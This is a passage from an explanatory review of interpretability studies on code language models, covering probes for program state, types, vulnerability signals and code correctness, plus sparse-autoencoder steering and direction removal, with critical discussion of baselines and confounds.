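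The model could not have recalled all these states from its training data. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the texts never showed a grid after one to five instructions. With the strongest probe, accuracy for the robot's position fell steadily from 93.3% after one instruction to 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight, as expected if errors build up during tracing. The model probably did recall some states, because the linear probe's accuracy for direction jumped from 51.5% to 59.9% between the fifth and sixth instructions, where the states begin to resemble final grids from training.

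Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states one and two instructions further ahead, and compared them with a baseline that is given the robot's true current state and predicts no change. One instruction ahead, the baseline scored 83.9% and the best probe 79.2%. Two ahead, the best probe scored 77.3% and the baseline 75.6%, but the other two probes still scored below the baseline. The comparison favours the baseline, because the probes can only recover the current state imperfectly from the model. Even so, a lead of 1.7 percentage points is weak evidence for Jin and Rinard's suggestion that the model encodes what it is going to write.

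### Changing the meaning of the instructions

The high scores have another possible explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis. The hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to carry out the instructions itself. A control task with random labels cannot test this, because random labels have no connection with the instructions. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and changed what the instructions mean:

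1. Save the model's hidden states while it writes programs.
2. Run the programs normally and train a probe to predict the robot's states.
3. Give the instructions new meanings and run the same programs again from the same starting grids.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the original hidden states.
5. Compare the accuracy of the two probes.

If the hidden states contain only a record, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. If they contain the robot's actual state, the new probe has to convert that state into a different one, so it should do worse.

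The "flipped" version swaps left and right turns. In the "adversarial" version, every instruction changes meaning. For example, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. In the table, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles. The first coordinate is the number of squares east, and the second is the number of squares north.

| Instruction | Original meaning | Flipped | Adversarial |
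|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |

Probe accuracy fell in every case:

| Probe | Original meaning | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

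Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis because of these drops, but they do not claim that the whole score comes from the model. The probe with two hidden layers still reached 76.1% under meanings the model had never encountered, so a capable probe can supply much of the interpretation itself. The small drop for the flipped version is easier to reconcile with their view because a probe can often get the flipped state by mirroring the original one.

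The adversarial version is a weak control in one respect: four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in normal Karel, so which way it faces is probably harder to track from any kind of record. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that some sets of programs may be easier to trace under one set of meanings than another.

The flipped version avoids this problem, but the model is also given the final grids, which are correct only under the original meaning. Information about where the robot should end up would therefore favour the original probe, even if the model did not trace the program. In another experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and gave the model programs to process. The linear probe's drop for the flipped version shrank from 5.9 to 0.4 percentage points, while the drop for the adversarial version was still 7.0. The model was not trained on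 empty final grids, so its hidden states may have been less reliable. But the final grids may well account for part of the original 5.9-point drop.

This semantic probing intervention changes only the labels, not the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose the next instruction.

### From Karel to real programs

Jin and Rinard's result counts against the claim that next-token training can never produce representations of meaning. It does not show that a large model traces Python in the same way, because their model learned a single tiny language from texts in which the program always matched the grids. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that real code is harder because a branch may depend on a random number or on a reply from another service, and a model may skip the steps of a long loop. The model then has to track several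 possible states and how likely each one is.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether code in real software projects passes its tests, both now and at later steps. They used two open models running as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random passing case above a random failing one, where 0.5 is guessing. For one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, AUROC on the SWE-Bench-Pro tasks was about 0.82 for the current code, 0.65 for the code 25 steps later and 0.60 for 50 steps later.

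Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states reflect how difficult the task is, since an agent with an easy task is more likely to pass at any later step. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, but that control does not rule out this explanation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict success from the prompt alone.

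### Types in Python and Java

Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, probed SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion) for the types of variables and function results. They generated matching programs in Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. In each one, the model has to complete a function call, marked here with a question mark:

```python
def f_a(x):
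    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_a` fits, because `n` is a number and `f_b` needs something with a length. Linear probes predicted the type of `n` and the type of the result from the hidden state at the gap, each from eight possibilities. Gorgone and Carcassi also tested the probes on programs with misleading names, such as a number called `var_str`. The table gives selectivity for probes trained on Python without annotations. The highest possible selectivity is 87.5, because guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

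| Property and test language | CodeLlama | CodeLlama, misleading names | SantaCoder | SantaCoder, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type, Python without annotations | 84 | 61 | 85 | 76 |
| Argument type, Java | 47 | 28 | 73 | 53 |
| Result type, Python without annotations | 44 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| Result type, Java | 45 | 25 | 53 | 27 |

The transfer to Java is the best evidence that the probes found more than surface patterns. A list is written `["a", "b"]` in Python and `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in these Java programs, but SantaCoder's hidden states still separated most of the types. Names matter too, since misleading ones lowered every score in the table.

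The evidence that the models infer the result of a call is weaker. In Java, the programmer declares the type of `y` just before the call, so a probe may only be picking up the declared type from the text. Without annotations, the scores of 44 and 40 correspond to accuracies of about 56% and 52%. Probes for the right function did little better than chance on these programs.

The selectivity figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because in practice they are just accuracy minus chance. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one fixed label, which a probe could memorise. Gorgone and Carcassi drew a new random label for every example, so a probe had nothing to memorise and its control accuracy stayed near chance. They consider this reasonable because the names and values in their programs are random anyway. The tests with Java and misleading names are the real controls in this study. Gorgone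 and Carcassi do not claim that the models use the type information when they write code.

### Whether the model's own layers can decode the answer

A probe may find an answer in a model's hidden state at layer 5 that later layers cannot decode. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *From Brewing into Resolution*, using 24,300 short Python programs and 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every program produces a single digit, and the prompt ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so the model's next token should be the answer.

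They call an answer available at the first layer where a linear probe predicts it correctly. To find out whether the model can decode it as well, they used a procedure called context-stripped decoding:

1. Run the full prompt and save the hidden state of the last token after a given layer.
2. Start a second run with a prompt that contains the question but not the program.
3. After the same layer, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
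4. Let the remaining layers finish, and subtract the scores that they give without the replacement.

If the correct digit now has the highest score, the remaining layers have decoded it without access to the program. The answer is ready at the first layer where both this procedure and the probe give the correct digit.

For answers that became both available and ready in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the two points were an average of 10.7 layers apart, or about 38% of the model's depth. The average gaps for all 16 models ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. A correct prediction by chance from an early probe would make the gap look longer, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct predictions at two or three consecutive layers.

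An answer that is not ready may still help the model, because in a normal run the later layers can also use the program. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answer never became ready, its output was correct in 17.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits.

A probe by itself can wrongly suggest that a model has solved a problem, as programs with nested function calls show. When Chen and colleagues increased the nesting from one call to three, the probe still found the answer at about the same depth in the model, but the share of programs whose answer became ready and led to a correct output fell from 61.1% to 2.5%.

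The model can use some of this information if it is copied into later layers. Chen and colleagues took programs whose answer had become available but not ready, with no digit clearly favoured in the late layers. They copied the hidden state from the layer where the probe first succeeded into the last few layers, and the model then gave the correct answer for 22 to 38% of these programs, depending on the type of program.

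They also compared programs that repeat a calculation in a loop with programs that write out the same steps one by one:

```python
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
```

Writing the last line four times instead of using the loop also leaves `a` at 5. The probe found the answer at similar depths in both versions, but the written-out version became ready less often. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Chen and colleagues traced the difference for two-variable programs like this one to the feed-forward parts of late layers. Copying the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the matching written-out run closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score. Copying outputs from a random program instead closed 29.5%.

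This changes the model's computation, so it supports a causal claim that a probe alone could not. The effect on the final answers was much smaller. The matched outputs corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, and the random ones corrected none.

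## Whether hidden states mark code as vulnerable

Language models working as agents, using tools over many steps, have found previously unknown security flaws in real software. They do much worse when asked whether a single function is vulnerable. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on pairs of C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix. For 37 of the models, correctly labelled pairs did not clearly outnumber pairs labelled the wrong way round. Several research groups have therefore trained probes to test whether a model's hidden states contain a better answer than the one it gives.

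### Types of weakness and a direction for vulnerability

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) probed eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, including versions of CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5. They used three sets of C code, with 423, 1,618 and 4,101 pairs of vulnerable and fixed versions. For their main probes, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens to get one vector per version.

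Some of the probes classified vulnerable code by which of two types of weakness it had, such as buffer overflows (writing outside a block of memory) or injection attacks (where a program runs a user's input as a command). Their median AUROC was 0.877. Other probes classified code as vulnerable or fixed. Their AUROC was at most 0.648, and a small nonlinear probe did no better.

Melo and colleagues conclude that the models represent patterns of vulnerability well but safety poorly. However, a probe can tell some types of vulnerability apart by what the code does. Code with an injection flaw often builds database queries or shell commands, while code with a buffer overflow copies memory. A probe can't use this kind of difference to separate a vulnerable function from its fix, because both do the same job and may differ in a single line. Where different types of vulnerability occurred in similar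 code, as with different kinds of memory error, AUROC in one model was only 0.58 to 0.72.

The researchers also looked for a single direction from fixed to vulnerable code. For each layer, they computed

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

where v̄ is the average vector of the vulnerable versions, s̄ is the average vector of the fixed ones, and ‖v̄ − s̄‖ is the length of the difference. They computed d on training pairs and applied it to other pairs. If v and s are the two vectors of a pair, the direction orders the pair correctly when (v − s)·d is greater than zero.

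In the main analysis, the direction ordered 87 to 88% of pairs correctly in layers 3 through 23, and 70% in layer 27, the last. Guessing would give 50%. Averages for groups of models were between 83 and 86%. Directions computed from one family of flaws, such as memory errors, also correctly ordered an average of 83.9% of pairs from other families.

### How pairs can be ordered when programs cannot be classified

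A small example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and there are three pairs. The average difference between the vulnerable and fixed versions is (0.3, 0.4). Dividing this by its length, 0.5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). A version's position along d is 0.6 times its first entry plus 0.8 times its second.

| Pair | Fixed version | Vulnerable version | Position of fixed | Position of vulnerable |
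|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.3, 1.4) | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| B | (4.0, 2.0) | (4.1, 2.8) | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| C | (2.0, 6.0) | (2.5, 6.0) | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The vulnerable version lies further along in all three pairs. But the fixed version of C lies further along than the vulnerable versions of A and B, because the programs differ from each other far more than the two versions of one program do. A vulnerable version lies further along than a fixed one in six of the nine combinations, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. No threshold labels more than four of the six versions correctly.

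Melo and colleagues call this pattern relational encoding. In their view, the models represent one piece of code as riskier than another, rather than classifying each piece as vulnerable or secure. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a probe trained on PrimeVul, another set of C and C++ pairs. The probe gave the two versions different labels in about a quarter of the test pairs, and in about nine in ten of those it correctly identified which version was vulnerable. In the remaining pairs it gave both versions the same label, so one label was always wrong, and accuracy over all functions was only 59 to 60%.

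"Relational" may describe the measurement better than the model, because the model processes one version of the code at a time and the researchers subtract one vector from the other. A signal that is slightly stronger in vulnerable code, but small compared with the differences between programs, would produce all of these results without the model representing any comparison. Similarly, nearly everyone weighs more after a large meal than before it, but you can't tell from a person's weight whether they have eaten.

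### What else differs within a pair

Comparing code before and after a fix controls for what the two versions share, but they still differ systematically in ways other than the vulnerability. The most obvious difference is length, because many fixes add a check. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs. Labelling the shorter version as vulnerable ordered more pairs correctly than any of their probes did.

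Melo and colleagues report the opposite for their main dataset, saying that its vulnerable code is 20% longer on average. But *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the dataset, found that the fixed snippets were longer, by an average of 71 to 136 tokens depending on the model's tokeniser. That figure covers many programming languages and the later study used only C, so both statements could be true, or one could be a mistake. Either way, a consistent difference in length could be enough to define a direction.

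To control for length, Melo and colleagues predicted the hidden states from the length of the code and subtracted the prediction. After this correction, the best AUROC of the probe that classifies single programs stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 in every model. They give no corrected figure for the 87 to 88% result on pairs, which length could more easily explain.

Length could have a large effect on this direction because each token contributes less to an average as the input gets longer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in the hidden states of certain tokens, usually including the first, are thousands of times larger than typical entries. In LLaMA2-7B, these large values appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant whatever the input, and fade in the last layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour in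 the newer Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*.

Suppose one entry is 2,000 for the first token and close to zero for all others. Its average is about 20 in a program of 100 tokens and about 16 in a program of 125. This gap of about 4 would be much larger than most other differences between the two versions, so d would mainly measure length.

This would fit what Melo and colleagues observed. They computed d from hidden states without rescaling them, and d pointed in almost the same direction from layer 3 to layer 23 but in an unrelated direction in the last layer. This explanation is only a conjecture, and it assumes that they averaged over tokens for this analysis, as they did for the positions they plotted. Leaving the first token out of the average would be a simple way to test it.

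Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether code length could account for their probes' results. They trained linear probes on averaged hidden states from 67 models and counted how often a probe scored the vulnerable version of a piece of code higher than the fixed version. Their baseline was a classifier that uses only how often each name and symbol occurs in the code, without a language model.

| Test pairs | Number | Probe | Word-frequency baseline |
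|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% |
| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 78% (median) | 64% |
| Fix made the code shorter | 125 | 55% (median) | 45% |

The second row is good evidence that the probes detected more than code length. The third row suggests that they mostly recognised what a typical fix adds, such as a bounds check, since they did little better than guessing when the fix removed code. In most of the training pairs, the fix added code, so the probes had little opportunity to learn anything else. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not probe an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the 78% depends on what the models learned.

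Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect code changes in general. To find out, they would need pairs from changes unrelated to security, such as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and the only suitable dataset they mention has 16 examples, in C++. They suggest using the direction to judge whether a proposed change makes code safer or riskier, but if the direction responds to added checks, it could miss a fix that deletes a dangerous call.

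### Python flaws of unfamiliar types

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, gave probes a harder test. Wiryadi trained the probes on Python functions with four types of flaw, including SQL injection, and on the fixed versions of those functions. The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing one function. The training and test data came from different projects. Across five models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its fixed version in 61 to 67% of cases.

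This is well below the 87 to 88% for C, probably because the probes were tested on a different dataset as well as on new types of flaw. Melo and colleagues tested transfer between families of flaws within one dataset, where fixes may have features in common, such as adding a few lines. On vulnerabilities that overlapped with the training types, Wiryadi's probes ordered 64 to 80% of pairs correctly.

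For single functions, though, Wiryadi's probes did better than the C probes. On held-out code with the four familiar types of flaw, they had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, compared with at most 0.648 for the C probes. This may be partly because flaws like SQL injection have standard repairs, which a probe can learn to recognise. It may also help that Wiryadi's probes used the largest value of each entry across tokens instead of the average, so a single informative token could stand out. In Lbath and Amini's detector, replacing the learned token weights with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points.

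So the categorical signal is not always as weak as in Melo and colleagues' study, but neither pattern is settled. In Wiryadi's preliminary runs, probes for flaws that occur mainly in C and C++ did no better than chance, and it is unclear whether the language, the amount of data or the type of flaw was responsible. Wiryadi also gives no baseline using length or word frequency, so the 61 to 67% could partly reflect the code that fixes tend to add.

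### Predicting insecure code from the prompt

A model can also introduce a flaw in code it writes. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, tested whether hidden states predict such flaws before the model writes anything. They used programming tasks in five languages, each with one test for whether the code works and another for whether it is secure. They changed one letter, three letters or one token of the prompt. In one Python task, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder.

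Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness. Each probe used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict whether the generated code would both work and be secure. The mean AUROC was about 0.70 for each of the three models, which had 30 to 70 billion parameters.

Prediction worked better for weaknesses in handling untrusted input (0.753 on average) than for unsafe settings, such as a weak encryption algorithm (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the end of the prompt already reflects the function's overall shape, including any step that checks the input, whereas a single setting depends on the token the model picks when it reaches that point in the code. They grouped the weaknesses by hand and say the finding still needs independent confirmation.

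The AUROC of 0.70 here is not comparable to the 0.648 for the C code, because each probe here only had to distinguish variants of essentially one prompt, while Melo and colleagues' probes had to work across hundreds of programs.

The probes may also have scored well without detecting anything specific to security. Sternfeld and colleagues made 18 changes to every token and held back a fifth of the data for testing, so the training data probably included other changes to the same tokens. A probe could then do well by recognising which token was changed. A classifier given only the altered prompt would have tested this, but they don't report one. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work had similar scores, so much of the signal may reflect whether the code fails in general.

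### When a probe outperforms the model's answer

Probes often rank a vulnerable function above its fix more reliably than the same model does when asked. The five models Wiryadi tested gave both functions the same verdict in 72 to 97% of pairs. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" gives a finer score, but it ranked the vulnerable function higher in only 34 to 58% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. The probes did better with every model, but when the models reasoned step by step first, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five.

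Cichoń and Dmitruk found a larger gap between probes and written verdicts. Across six models, the written verdicts ordered 50 to 57% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half right, while the probes ordered about 81% correctly. Lbath and Amini used the same prompt for a probe and for the model's direct verdict, and the verdict was 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) had already reported scores of 69 to 82 for linear probes and 40 to 51 for prompts with examples.

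These comparisons favour the probe because it learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled functions, while the model got at most a few examples. The word-frequency baseline, trained on the same labels as Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes, also beat the model's written verdicts, ordering 73% of pairs correctly. Outperforming those verdicts is therefore not enough to show that the model computes information about security that is missing from its answers. The probe's advantage over the baseline on pairs of equal length is better evidence of this.

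Even then, the result shows only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model used it to reach its verdict. Neither Melo and colleagues nor Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether the model used it by shifting hidden states along the direction.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) provides some evidence from such shifts in code generation. Adding a security direction to the residual stream made a generated database query handle input safely instead of unsafely, and the reverse shift did the opposite. Such a direction can influence the code a model writes, but it may not be the one Melo and colleagues found, and it may not affect verdicts.

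Models' verdicts seem to depend mostly on features of the code that a fix doesn't change. For 64 of the 68 models, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function got the same answer more often than they would if the model judged each independently. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' predictions shift when researchers change classic code metrics, simple measures of properties such as size and complexity. A model that flags a function for being long and complicated will usually flag the fixed version too, even if its hidden states reflect the added check.

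## Features linked to the correctness of generated code

Most faults in generated code are unrelated to security, such as looping over the odd positions of a list when the task requires the even ones. Researchers have looked for internal features that track whether a model's program will pass its tests, and some have changed those features to see whether the programs improve.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

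Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network learns more features than its hidden states have dimensions and so stores them as overlapping directions.

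Suppose a hidden state has two entries and must represent three features: loops, strings and division. The network could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three features change the first entry, so that neuron seems to have no clear meaning. But if only the loop feature is present, the hidden state is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Only the loop feature's dot product is positive, so the feature is easy to identify. If loops and strings occur together, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features are still recognisable, but at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

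A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the features again. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a longer list of activations a, one for each feature:

a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers. JumpReLU keeps a value if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the activations:

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

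Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in a)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features.

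Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, a researcher can read the texts that activate it most, or multiply its direction by the model's final matrix to see which next tokens it makes more likely. The researcher can also compare its activations with a known fact about each input, such as whether the model's program passed its tests. A label chosen this way is a hypothesis, because the feature may respond to something that is only correlated with passing.

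### Steering with a direction and removing it

Researchers can test a label by changing the model along the feature's direction d. Steering adds a multiple of d to the hidden states at a chosen layer during generation:

x′ = x + α·d

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Removal changes the weights permanently. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

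W′ = W − W·dᵀ·d

where d is a row vector of length 1. Suppose a matrix would write (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8). The part along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the changed matrix writes (2, 1) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along d.

Because of superposition, removing one feature's direction can also weaken other features. In the three-feature example, removing the loop direction (1, 0) also shortens the string direction to (0, 0.87) and the division direction to (0, −0.87). Real hidden states have far more entries, so any two directions overlap less, but these states also hold far more features.

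### Choosing features in Gemma 2

Tahimic and Cheng studied Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python tasks. Each prompt contained a description, three test cases and the line `# Solution:`. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did.

The study used published SAEs for all 26 layers and recorded each feature's activation at the last token of the prompt. It discarded features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. It used half of the tasks for choosing features, a tenth for setting thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for testing. The separate test tasks matter because a search through more than 400,000 features will find some that fit the selection tasks by chance.

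To choose features for prediction, they used a t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero activations on tasks the model solved, and N₁ is the number of those tasks. The other three symbols are the same quantities for tasks it failed. For a feature that predicts errors, the two groups are swapped.

The features used for steering were meant to be active on solved tasks and inactive on failed ones, so each feature was scored by the share of solved tasks on which it was active minus the share of failed tasks on which it was active. The highest-scoring feature, number 11225 in layer 16, scored 0.221, far below the 1 that a perfect separation would give. If it was active on 40% of the solved tasks, for instance, it was also active on about 18% of the failed ones.

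The prediction features are measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so they can reflect only the prompt, including how difficult the task is. Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless describe them as reacting to code. They interpret the error feature as detecting anomalies such as null values, because its direction makes "None" more likely, and they say the correctness feature also activates on incorrect programs that are neatly formatted.

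A model's hidden states before generation can help predict whether its code will be correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a probe on Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.842 after controlling for prompt length, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The probe may still be detecting task difficulty, which this control does not rule out.

### An alarm that almost always sounds

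Tahimic and Cheng report an F1 score of 0.821 for the error feature and 0.504 for the correctness feature. They conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code, and they suggest using the error feature to flag code for developers to review. But both features have an AUROC of only about 0.6, so neither ranks tasks much better than chance.

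F1 depends on how common errors are. The model fails 70.1% of the tasks, so an alarm that always sounds has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824

Tahimic and Cheng do not make this comparison. The table adds the two constant answers, calculated from the pass rate, to their results.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error feature | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
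| Always predicting failure | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Correctness feature | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Always predicting success | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

If the pass rate is the same on the test tasks, the error feature flags about 982 of every 1,000 tasks: 690 of the 701 that the model fails and 292 of the 299 that it solves. A developer who followed these flags would review almost everything. Only the correctness feature, which Tahimic and Cheng regard as the failure, does better than always giving the same answer. The apparent asymmetry between right and wrong code arises mostly because the model fails more often than it succeeds.

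The same calculation applies to the checks of the alarm's stability. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which passes 38.4% of the tasks, the error feature has an F1 of 0.772, while a constant alarm, which flags every program, would have 0.762. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4, which makes the choice of tokens more random, increased F1 to 0.986. A constant alarm would reach the same score if about 97% of the programs failed, and programs generated at a high temperature usually fail more often.

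Base rates also matter when interpreting the results of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025). The paper's detector classifies finished functions, half of them buggy and half patched, using SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma. It selects the features whose activations differ most between the two versions of a function, in either direction, and feeds them to a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). The best F1 scores were 0.89 on 90 recent bugs, 0.76 on 488 bugs from Defects4J, and 0.67 on 162 bugs that people had inserted into HumanEval solutions. Because half the functions are buggy, always answering "buggy" would also score 0.67. The 0.89 is well above that, but the test set was a fifth of the 90 pairs, or only about 36 functions.

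Melo and colleagues found that the Gemma features outperformed three fine-tuned transformers and classifiers based on word frequency. They did not test a classifier on the plain hidden states, so it is unclear whether the SAE helped. They also did not change any features to see how the model would respond, and they warn that SAEs can produce interpretable-looking features even from untrained networks.

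One example shows how imprecise a feature's label can be. A Java function builds a database address and adds a slash even when the database has no name. Feature 6111 is highly active where the function joins text. The patched version also joins text, so the feature may mark code where this kind of bug can occur rather than the bug itself.

### Correctness directions from pairs of programs

Researchers can also compute a correctness direction from the hidden states without an SAE. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025) gave four models a task together with either its reference solution or a failing attempt by a language model. They subtracted one hidden state from the other and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences varied most. They then scored candidate programs by their position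 along that direction.

The direction was better at identifying the correct program than the model's own probabilities or its stated confidence. Using it to rank several generated programs raised the pass rate on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use external libraries, by an average of 51.1% over the model's single answer. Picking one of the generated programs at random raised the pass rate by 32.5%, so ranking with the direction improved on random choice by roughly 14%.

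A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested 576 combinations of method, prompt, model and data. The models had to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Using the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect programs generally worked better than PCA, but no other choice was best on both benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, for example, averaging over all tokens gave 71 to 77% and using only the last token gave 48 to 54%, but on HumanEval the last token worked better.

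Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to isolate correctness by fitting the direction on pairs of programs that differed in a single fault, such as `a + b` changed to `a - b`. This direction separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. But on BigCodeBench's own candidates, it picked the right program only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on reference solutions and failing attempts. They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself differs from judging independent attempts.

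In each ordinary pair, the correct program is a reference solution and the incorrect one was written by a language model, so the direction could partly reflect who wrote the code rather than whether it is correct. Single-fault pairs do not have this difference, and the direction fitted on them did no better than guessing on BigCodeBench. On HumanEval, however, it still picked the correct program 47.6% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the direction fitted on ordinary pairs, so authorship cannot explain the whole result. Authorship is also less of a problem when ranking generated programs, because a language model wrote all the candidates.

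### Programs fixed and programs broken

Adding feature 11225 to Gemma's hidden states fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the right ones. One task asked for the number of times each character occurs in a string. The original program returned zero for every character. With the feature added, the model wrote a loop that counted them correctly.

These percentages refer to groups of different sizes. Out of 1,000 tasks, the model without steering writes 701 wrong programs and 299 right ones. Steering would fix about 28 and break about 44, so the pass rate would fall from 29.9% to about 28.3%. Tahimic and Cheng chose the strength that fixed the most wrong programs, without counting the right ones it broke, so weaker steering might have done less harm.

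One proposal is to steer the model only when the error feature predicts a failure. But that feature incorrectly predicts failure on about 292 of the 299 tasks the model solves. If steering breaks these flagged programs as often as others, selective steering would still break about 43 correct programs.

As controls for steering, Tahimic and Cheng used the unchanged model and one layer 1 feature that did not distinguish solved from failed tasks. The unchanged model fixes nothing by definition, so beating it shows only that steering has some effect. Any change that alters enough programs will make a few of them right by luck. When they removed the control feature from the weights, 5.5% of wrong programs became right and 19.0% of right ones broke. Per 1,000 tasks, that is about 39 fixed and 57 broken, nearly the same ratio as for steering with the correctness feature. The comparison is rough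 because removal and steering are different interventions, but it weakens the case that the 4.04% fixed by steering reflects a repair mechanism.

Steering towards errors failed more obviously. It needed a strength of 287, about ten times as much, and the model then filled its programs with the digit 8. The control feature also ruined the output at this strength.

Tahimic and Cheng also found that steering with the correctness feature raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points. They infer that prompts should put test examples before long descriptions. This may be good advice, but the steering that raised attention also broke more programs than it fixed. Varying the prompt would test the advice directly.

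### What removal damaged

Removing the correctness direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs (about 250 of 299). Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code.

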